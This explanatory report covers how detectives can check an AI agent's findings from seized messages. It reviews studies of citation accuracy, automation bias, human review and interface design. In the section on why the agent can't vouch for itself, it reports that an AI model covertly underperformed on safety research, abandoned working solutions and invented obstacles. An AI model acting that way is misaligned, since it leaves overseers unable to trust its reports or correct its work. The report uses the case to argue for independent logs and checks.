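In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check analyses by a ChatGPT tool that writes and runs code. Participants imagined that an intern had given the tool a dataset and a question and wasn't sure the answer was right. They could read the tool's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original, intermediate and final tables, but they couldn't ask the tool anything further.

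Most of the answers had errors that were easy to overlook. In one task, the question was how many different products customers had returned, but the tool counted the number of units. An agent makes the same kind of mistake if it counts messages about meetings instead of the meetings themselves.

In 41 of the 52 checks, analysts began by examining the procedure to see what the AI had done, usually with the tables to help them follow it. On 31 occasions, an analyst noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed it. In 17 of these, the analyst went on to examine the data to see whether it made sense, and in 13 of those 17, they switched to the data from the procedure. One analyst read the explanation, suspected that the tool had failed to group flights by their codes, and opened the final table to find out. This order makes sense because analysts can use the procedure to find where an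 error could be, then check the data to see whether it affected the answer.

Some of the most useful checks took seconds. One analyst checked that a set of percentages added up to 100. Another thought 2,800 flights was a lot for one day, and a third noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. A detective could notice that one of the six meetings took place while the officer was abroad.

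The tool's explanation also misled people. One analyst used it to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched. Gu and colleagues recommend that analysts spell out what they expect and compare the result with it. It would be safer still to form that expectation before reading the explanation, for example by counting the meetings on one phone by hand.

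The study describes how people check, but it can't show which way works best, because analysts chose their own approach. The practice task also contained an error, which gave them reason to be suspicious. In ordinary work, people may not check at all. When Chen and colleagues observed seven data scientists before designing MUSE, three relied on their tool's output unless it seemed wrong. MUSE is meant to make checking easier by prompting the user for what they want to verify and then writing a short script to test it. In the bribery case, the script might list any two meetings on the same day. But a language model writes the script, so the script can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

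### How often do citations support the claims?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) emphasises the difference between citing a source that doesn't exist and citing one that doesn't support the claim. Leading models now rarely give a dead link, but they often cite a page that doesn't support the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed a check against the page. A user who clicks a link and sees a relevant page could easily conclude the claim is sound.

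These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. An AI judge checked the claims, and uncertain verdicts counted as failures. The method also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences just before it, some of which may have had nothing to do with that source. But an earlier audit got similar results. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to public AI systems in August 2025 and found that 40% to 80% of deep research agents' citations were accurate. Other benchmarks have found higher accuracy, including one cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* on which it ranged from 78% to 94%. These results vary too much for a detective to assume any particular error rate for a new tool.

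More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use its tools only twice, 79% of the cited claims passed. With 150 uses, 17% did. The pass rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. Both are older models, but the result is a warning for investigations, where analysts use agents to go through a lot of material.

Exact quotations are easier to check than links, because ordinary software can confirm that the words appear in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models to answer medical questions from official guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported 78% of its claims.

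Most of the unsupported claims had a basis in the guidelines, but the models had often quoted too little to support them. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. In the bribery case, the agent might support "The developer paid the officer £5,000 for the permit" with the words "five, as agreed". The quotation is real, but it doesn't show who paid, who received the money or what it was for. The surrounding messages might show this.

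A conclusion can also overstate the evidence even when every citation is accurate. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. Their software searched the cited documents for evidence for and against each main conclusion in a report, and an AI judge then rated how far the conclusion overstated that evidence. They tested seven systems, including models released in 2026, on four sets of questions. For every system and question set, the judge rated at least 22% of the conclusions as materially overstated. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's "materially overstated" ratings, so the exact shares are uncertain.

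Smoothing is easy to miss in an investigation. One message shows that the officer met the developer on Monday, and another shows that the permit went through on Thursday. Both links work and each message supports its part of the story, so a detective who opens the links one at a time will find nothing wrong. But neither message supports the conclusion that the meeting secured the permit.

The agents overstate their conclusions partly because they seldom read the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. A police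 force could require both, since seized messages are short enough for an agent to read in full.

### Do people open the links?

Links to sources help only if someone follows them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits.

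Most of those people were probably looking up something minor, but people also open few links when their task is to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They used ChatGPT's references the most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied with most of the answers. Professional duty doesn't guarantee checking either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers of scientific papers admitted they don't check references thoroughly.

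The students were more willing to hover over a reference than to open it, which suggests that software should show the source passage beside the claim. This works well for seized messages, because the detective can read a message and the ones before and after it in a few seconds.

### Is the source itself reliable?

A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is lying or mistaken. Links count as confirmed based on letter-and-number grades, which account for this by rating the source and the information separately. The UNODC manual has four grades for each.

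| Grade | The source | Grade | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | There is no doubt about its reliability | 1 | There is no doubt about its accuracy |
| B | It has mostly been reliable | 2 | The source knows it first-hand, but the official passing it on does not |
| C | It has mostly been unreliable | 3 | The source does not know it first-hand, but other information supports it |
| X | Nobody can judge its reliability | 4 | The source does not know it first-hand, and nothing else supports it |

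If a dependable informant repeats a rumour that the officer takes bribes, the grade is B4. If a habitual liar repeats a story about a payment and bank records confirm it, the grade is C3. With a single overall grade, the informant's good reputation could make the rumour look stronger than the confirmed payment. NATO's version has six grades for the source and six for the information.

A model's confidence score describes the software's reading of a message, whereas these two grades describe the person who sent it and how they know what they said. Depending on the software, a score of 0.99 might describe how well a transcript fits the sound, how likely "Harris" is to be a person's name, or how closely a message matches a search. Speech-to-text software can give 0.99 to the words "he's in my pocket" even when the developer is only boasting to a friend. An interface should therefore show the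 score and both grades separately.

The grades also have to stay with the information. If an agent rewrites a B4 rumour as a plain sentence in its report, the reader can no longer see that it was doubtful, even if the link beside it is accurate.

### Which claims should the detective check?

Checking every claim may take too long. Suppose the agent's report contains 40 claims, two of which are false, and the detective checks *n* of the claims at random. The chance of missing both false claims is (40 − *n*)(39 − *n*) / (40 × 39).

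| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one false claim | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 30 | 94% | 56% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

A detective who checks 30 claims will probably find a false one, but there is a 44% chance that at least one false claim stays in the report. These figures also assume that the detective recognises every false claim they check. If they recognise only four in five, the chance of finding at least one falls to 36% with ten checks and 84% with 30.

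Random checks are much better at exposing a report with many false claims than at showing that a report is accurate. If ten of a report's 40 claims were false, ten random checks would find at least one of them 96% of the time. But finding no errors is weak evidence that the report is accurate, because even with nine false claims, ten checks would miss them all about 5% of the time.

The detective could instead start with the ten claims that seem most likely to be false, such as those that depend on a nickname, a poor recording or several messages combined. Each false claim has a 25% chance of being among ten chosen at random, so choosing by risk finds more errors only if it raises that chance.

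Software can help an analyst choose which claims to check. In tests against the judgments of two annotators with legal training, *GANDR* caught 88% of the claims that needed attention, and 80% of the claims it flagged did need it. If a report had two false claims and a tool had an 88% chance of catching each one independently, it would flag at least one of them 98% of the time. But a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms in a report with only two errors, because there would be more true claims to flag by mistake. The tool also can't catch an error in a claim it didn't extract from the text.

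Choosing which claims to check by risk makes even more sense when some false claims do more harm than others. Suppose five of the 40 claims accuse a named person, each claim is equally likely to be false, and a false accusation does 20 times as much harm as any other false claim. Ten random checks would prevent 25% of the expected harm. Checking the five accusations and five other claims would prevent 78%, although it would find no more false claims on average.

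Random checks are still necessary because the detective may misjudge which claims are risky. If both false claims look routine, checking only the ten riskiest will find neither. Checking only risky claims also doesn't show how accurate the rest of the report is. A sensible compromise is to check every accusation and every flagged claim, then a random handful of the others. If any of that handful is false, the detective has misjudged the risk and should read the rest.

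### Why can't the agent vouch for itself?

The quickest check is to ask the agent how it reached a conclusion, but its answer comes from the same model and usually from the same material. If the agent wrongly merged M. Harris with Mike H., its explanation will probably contain the same error. The explanation may also not describe how the agent actually reached the conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites research that examined a model's internal workings and found that whether the model attached a citation to a statement was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

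An agent may also hide poor work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this, and that staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Nobody has shown that agents do this in police investigations, but a detective who relied on the agent's account would have little chance of noticing.

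Asking a system to check its own claims against the sources can still help. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested claims that an existing paper came close to answering a new research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26, but also rejected three of the 12 correct claims. A detective could use such a check to remove obvious errors before doing their own, but not to replace it.

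For the same reason, the software that runs the agent should write the provenance log, not the agent itself. The log that MUSE reads contains both the agent's written reasoning, which is its own account, and the tools it used, with their inputs and outputs, which show what it did. If the agent wrote that it had searched all three phones and the log shows searches of only two, the detective can see the discrepancy. MUSE still depends partly on the agent, because it divides the log into stages using markers that the agent writes when it finishes each stage.

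Such a record can also help police account for their analyses. The law enforcement experts who advised Fischer and colleagues on MULTI-CASE asked for transparency, and its designers concluded that others must be able to follow and reproduce each step of an analysis so that someone can answer for it.

A log also helps an analyst find the cause of an error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes in research reports by comparing what each agent wrote with the material it had received. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent, which assembles the report from the other agents' notes. About 31% of the main agent's errors were claims its material didn't support, and the rest were faulty citations. Passages copied from a single document were wrong 3.8% of the time, compared with 62% for summaries of a whole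 set of search results. A language model made these judgements, and it matched human judgements on 76% of 50 sentences.

If the detective has little time, they should check the steps where the agent combined several messages. Once they find a false claim, they can use the log to see which other claims depend on the same step.

A rerun can expose mistakes that are hard to spot in the log, but only if it doesn't repeat them. Suppose ten of 100 claims are false, eight because of bad transcripts and two because the agent made mistakes. A second run from the same transcripts will probably expose the agent's two mistakes and repeat the other eight errors. The detective may then trust those eight claims more, because both runs produced them. A colleague who listens to the original recordings, without having read the report, is much more likely to find those eight errors.

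## Do people in charge catch the system's errors?

Links, logs and reruns help only if the detective notices when an answer is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The usual explanation is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the detective accepts a merge of two different men's records. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, the detective might never read the message in which the officer refuses the money, because the software didn't flag it.

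People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A person with the final say can therefore make a good system worse, so researchers have to count both kinds of mistake to find out whether oversight helps.

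### How often do trained people accept wrong answers?

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a court filing cited cases that did not exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the invented cases in an order that was later overturned on appeal. This shows that qualified people can miss such errors, but not how often they do.

Kahn and colleagues measured how often people catch a system's errors in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was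 right or wrong at random.

In the easier trials, participants could see for themselves whether the advice was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 18% of the public's answers changed to match it, compared with 8% of the cadets'. The paper's headline figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, are lower because they are shares of all these trials, including those with correct advice. Both groups kept their first answer after correct advice in about 45% of all these trials. The paper counts this as algorithm aversion, but judging by the number of trials, it probably includes many people whose first answer was already right.

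The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when testing and training were still under way. The difference was close to zero for the public. The cadets' courses on AI and military decisions may explain why they did better, but this experiment can't establish that, because the two groups differed in other ways and took the test three years apart.

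In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which reports the earlier experiment with the public, Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a limited background in AI to be the most prone to automation bias, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise the technology's limits. Kahn and colleagues say the results followed this pattern. If a police force gives detectives only a one-hour introduction to its new agent, they could be more prone to automation bias than if they had no training.

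*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a real investigation. In 16 sessions with real crime data, six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency used a tool that ranks past sexual offences by how likely they are to share an offender with the one under investigation. The analysts could check the tool's suggestions against a table of what the offender did in each crime, which did not depend on the AI's predictions. They opened the table 279 times in total, and at least ten times in each of 12 sessions.

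The analysts also noticed that one of the tool's charts was displaying incorrect data. Nobody had planned this as a test, so it is some of the most encouraging evidence that professionals notice a system's errors. But the analysts' habits varied widely. One opened the table only once in each of two sessions, for less than 20 seconds. The tool showed only the 20 highest-ranked crimes, so the analysts couldn't use it to notice a linked crime that ranked lower. Woodhams and colleagues don't report whether the analysts identified the crimes that really were linked.

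Other research also suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when they work in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own field.

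But experts may trust a system too little. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

### Better software leaves harder errors

Police already rely on human review in face recognition, where software suggests a match and a person confirms or rejects it. This review doesn't always work. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that the first known wrongful arrest related to face recognition happened in 2020.

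Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 people with no training in comparing faces to judge 12 pairs of photographs each. Nine of the pairs showed two different people whom a commercial system would have matched. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of these false matches at a loose security setting and 21% at a strict one. The strict setting had already removed the obvious errors, leaving only people who looked very much alike.

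The strict setting is still safer overall. In a million comparisons of different people, a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let 85 through. The strict setting, which wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% of them let about two through. But a force can't assume its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors after it upgrades the software.

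The choice of software also affects how many errors reviewers catch. The four systems in the study were about equally accurate, but reviewers accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some as from others. A force that chooses software on accuracy alone could therefore buy the system whose errors its staff are least able to spot.

Real reviewers may do better because they are trained, or worse because the photographs they work with are often poor. They also usually know that the software has found a match, which Edakoth and colleagues did not tell their participants.

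### When overriding does more harm than good

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions about the seized messages and gets 900 right. The detective reviews every answer, corrects 50 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrides 90 of the 900 correct answers. That leaves 860 correct answers, so joint accuracy is 86%, lower than the 90% the agent achieved alone.

Let *p* be the share of answers the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides. Review improves accuracy only if

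*c*(1 − *p*) > *wp*

To make the system in this example more accurate, the detective would have to correct more than 90% of its errors or wrongly override less than 5.6% of its correct answers. With both rates unchanged, the detective would improve a system that was right less than 83% of the time.

| Change to the example | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | System alone | With the detective |
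|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 90 | 90% | 86% |
| The detective corrects 95% of errors | 95 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% |
| The detective wrongly overrides only 5% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 90.5% |
| The system is right 80% of the time | 100 | 80 | 80% | 82% |
| The system is right 99% of the time | 5 | 99 | 99% | 89.6% |
| The detective reviews only 200 doubtful answers, which include 60 of the errors | 30 | 14 | 90% | 91.6% |

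The same detective does more damage when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overturn by mistake. The last row shows the most practical improvement. The detective is no better at judging answers, but reviews fewer of them, and a larger share of those are wrong.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some do more harm than others. Suppose all 1,000 answers are proposals to merge two contacts. In the first example of Horvitz's rule, a wrong merge did 1 unit of harm and a missed merge 0.6. With those values, the detective's review prevents 50 units of harm and causes 54, so it is still slightly harmful. If a wrong merge could send the police to an innocent man's door, it does 4 units of harm. The review then prevents 200 units and is clearly worthwhile, even though accuracy still falls to 86%.

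The face reviewers show the same conflict. They recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person, although Edakoth and colleagues had chosen difficult pairs. If 90 of 100 matches were correct, reviewers performing as they did at the strict setting would reject about 30 of the 90, along with eight of the ten false ones. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 68%, but only two innocent people would remain under suspicion instead of ten. A force might reasonably accept that, especially if it treats a rejected match as unresolved and looks for other evidence.

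These calculations cover only the answers the system gives. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a legal draft doesn't reveal which precedents it has missed, and that the only way to find them is to redo the research. A detective can at least sample the unread messages, but reading the agent's report carefully is no substitute for doing so.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

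The combination did 0.46 better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI is wrong either, so they would correct few of its errors and override many of its correct answers.

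*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger follow-up covering generative AI, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (0.35). The margins of error are too wide to say that this shortfall has grown since 2024, but it hasn't gone away as AI has improved.

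Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the follow-up included a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether a person improved on the AI. The agents may also have made mistakes in selecting papers or extracting numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

Both reviews suggest dividing the work between people and AI instead of having a person approve all of it. In the 2026 review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the task, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. In the bribery case, the agent could transcribe and sort the messages, and the detective could decide what the suspicious ones mean.

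People and AI can also judge the same material separately. The Max Planck Society's press release *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI together were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes that cancelled out.

In a police version, an agent that judges 90% of messages correctly and a detective who judges 80% correctly might each assess every message without seeing the other's answer. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 26% of the messages. A colleague who is also right 80% of the time then settles those. Overall accuracy rises to 92.8%, although both people are less accurate than the agent. But this takes far more human time than a quick review, and the benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same faulty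 transcript.

### What makes people question an answer?

One remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes users stop and think before continuing. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that in one-off decisions, such designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three such designs failed. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, and this group may have the greatest need for them.

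The main drawback is time, because the AI saves no reading if the detective has to judge all 10,000 messages first. It makes more sense to require an independent judgement only for decisions that could harm someone, such as whether a message implicates a named person. Users also dislike these designs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that, in earlier work, the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

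Ghosh and colleagues tested a lighter version on 214 people doing writing tasks with AI. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some participants had to answer short questions about its plan. One set covered what the plan assumed, and another covered how the result would change if one step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Using both sets brought no further benefit and may have been worse.

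However, participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a designer who asked users which version they preferred would have chosen the less effective one. For the detective, a useful question might be "What does this plan assume about M. Harris?"

#### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations can reduce people's over-reliance on a system, but they can also increase it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In other research, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

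Suppose the agent identifies M. Harris and Mike H. as the same man because both gave the same home address, and it shows the detective the two messages. The detective can check this in seconds. If the agent's explanation is instead that their writing styles are 94% similar, the detective has no practical way to check it and may simply be impressed by the figure.

The large reviews disagree about the average effect of AI explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but a 2026 analysis found that people improved more with AI that explained its answers. Both results could be true if newer systems give explanations that are easier to check, but the 2026 analysis can't establish the cause.

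In the 2024 review, showing users how confident the AI was made no significant difference on average. A single number can also pull the user's own estimate towards it, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving a range. A confidence score is probably more useful for deciding which answers a person should review. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes a method that learns where an AI is unreliable and directs a limited number of human checks there. This method is meant to achieve the improvement in the last row of the table, but it has been tested only on synthetic data and a survey, so its value to investigators is unproven.

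#### Making it as easy to disagree as to agree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting them took more effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

If the detective can accept a merge with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages over-reliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. It also recommends auditing a sample of the answers they agreed with, and making sure that people's careers don't suffer if they slow down the work by overriding the system. These steps take time, and a detective who has to write 300 reasons may start pasting in the same one.

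#### Planting errors on purpose

A force can test how well its detectives catch an AI system's errors by planting some. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and could revise theirs. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

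Participants rated how much they agreed with each of the AI's scores, and the researchers compared these ratings for 26 planted errors and 80 correct scores. When a planted error was paired with a correct score, the error got the lower rating about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants could therefore often tell the two apart, but this figure doesn't show how many errors they would have corrected. The errors were also large and everyone had already formed their own opinion, which made the errors easier to spot.

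Seeing the scores that the researchers had not changed reduced the participants' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the person who decided the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, which probably favours the AI.

In the bribery case, a supervisor could plant false and correct merges in the detective's queue to estimate both *c* and *w*. This takes many planted cases, because if a detective catches ten of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The software also has to remove every planted case afterwards, because an invented link to a real person must not end up in the evidence file.

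### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings they could adjust, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much smaller effect. In its experiment, 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed random posts, and others had a different control or none. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. People who had a slider but didn't use it felt no more in control. Having the real slider raised average satisfaction by at most 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, whereas a fake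 one raised it by about one point in the earlier study.

People felt no more in control with the working slider than with the fake one. Developers therefore can't tell whether a control works by asking detectives if they feel in control, and have to measure effective control instead.

Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people thought they performed better because they believed an AI was adapting a task to them, although there was no AI. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) examines this placebo effect, which could make any new investigation tool look better in a trial than it is.

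A small amount of real control can be useful, though. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) offered people a choice between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they could make only very small adjustments, and they performed better as a result. Limiting adjustments stops people from doing much damage, but it also stops them from correcting a large error. This approach suits numerical forecasts better than a decision to merge two men's records, which the detective can't adjust slightly.

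### Do analysts lose the skill to check?

Analysts who let software do the reading may gradually become worse at spotting mistakes. Hepenstal and colleagues argue that analysts build expertise at every stage of the work, including when they defend a conclusion to coworkers, and worry that automation could keep novices from ever developing it. They suggest that software which extracts names from reports should also present the reports' contents visually, so that analysts still learn what is normal.

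There is little direct evidence that analysts lose skill in this way. The 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis* don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which people with more confidence in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities kept checking. This finding is only a correlation and concerns effort rather than skill.

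If the detective in the worked example lost some skill and corrected 30% of errors instead of 50%, joint accuracy would fall from 86% to 84%. Analysts can stay in practice by reading a random 5% of the messages without the software. In the bribery case, that is 500 messages, or about 83 minutes of reading. The same sample can also be used to estimate recall.

Analysts also make plenty of mistakes without AI. *GenAI Mirage* (2023) reviews research in which forensic analysts reached different conclusions after learning details unrelated to the evidence. *Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2022) reports that digital forensics experts sometimes disagree, and that viewing images of child abuse every day can traumatise investigators. The National Crime Agency's tool was built partly to reduce this exposure.

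Often nobody has time to examine everything. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes how public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, now have twelve streams of footage to review instead of a single dashcam video. Watching all of it to check the AI would defeat the purpose of using the AI, but if they don't, the AI may miss the moment that would have cleared their client.

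An analyst using the system should therefore be compared with the same analyst working alone for the same amount of time. Suppose a detective recognises 80% of the relevant messages they read, but has time to read only a quarter of the messages in each case. Reading at random, they would find about 20% of the relevant ones. If software put 90% of the relevant messages into a pile that small, the same detective would find 72%. They would still miss 28% of the relevant messages, and if the software tended to leave out messages that favour the accused, those would be overrepresented among the ones missed.

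## What does an investigation system designed for human control look like?

Most of the experiments so far tested one control at a time, such as an editable list of search terms or a button that pauses an agent. A detective needs a system that combines such controls, and its designers must decide what to do when those controls conflict. Published examples are rare, partly because agencies keep their tools secret. Fischer and colleagues built one at the University of Konstanz, a prototype called MULTI-CASE, which follows guidelines its designers had helped to write.

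### General guidelines for AI products

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out 18 guidelines for any product that uses AI, several of which suit an investigation well. The researchers collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and academic papers, grouped them, and dropped those that were too vague or too narrow. Eight of the final 18 correspond to principles that co-author Horvitz had proposed twenty years earlier.

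| Guideline | Possible use in the bribery case |
|---|---|
| Make clear how well the system works | State how often name recognition misses a name |
| Make correction easy | Let the detective separate M. Harris from Mike H. in one step |
| Do less when in doubt | Suggest the merge with a dotted line |
| Explain why the system did something | Show the messages behind the suggested merge |
| Show the consequences of the user's actions | List the links that will change if the detective separates the two men |
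| Provide overall settings | Let the detective stop the software learning from clicks |

To test the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 people who design or study user interfaces to examine 20 popular products, including shopping sites, navigation apps and voice assistants. Participants found 313 examples of a product following a guideline and 277 of a product breaking one. The researchers then reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion. For eight of them, most of a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording.

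The test shows that the guidelines are relevant to many products and that designers can mostly understand them. It did not measure whether people make better decisions with products that follow them. None of the products was an investigation tool, and Amershi and colleagues say that high-risk fields may need their own guidelines.

"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" also leaves out anything a designer can't see on the screen, including Horvitz's rule for weighing the costs and benefits of acting. So a system could follow all 18 guidelines and still merge two men's records when the probability that they are the same person is far too low.

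The guideline that systems should learn from users' behaviour could harm an investigation. Software that followed it could push football messages down the list because the detective keeps skipping them. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard for a complex system to learn from its users while also showing them what their actions will change. A designer might reasonably favour learning in a music app, but showing the consequences should come first when the system handles evidence.

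The participants had the most trouble with the guidelines on social norms and bias. One thought a navigation app couldn't be biased, while another noticed that the app treated every walker as healthy. Amershi and colleagues conclude that a varied group of evaluators will find more problems, which is a reason to include people other than police officers when testing a police system.

### Guidelines for police and intelligence tools

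*Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* (Fischer, Miller and colleagues, 2022) gives a more specialised set of guidelines, written as part of a German research project on organised crime. The team included ethicists and researchers who study technology's place in society. They worked from an invented case in which an officer searches the phone of a man caught with blank vaccination certificates. The software ranks the man's girlfriend first among his contacts and flags the words "package" and "hospital" in their messages. The officer reads the messages, finds explicit images, and learns that the words refer to a delivery and a broken ankle.

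The team's six concerns are bias, privacy, opaque software, exaggerated expectations, the division of work between people and machines, and accountability. They argue that a remedy for one often worsens another. For example, software could filter out the girlfriend's messages so that no officer reads them. That would protect her privacy, but nobody would know whether the software had filtered them correctly. A force could ask someone outside the case to read a small sample, so that one stranger would see some of her messages instead of the investigating team seeing all of them.

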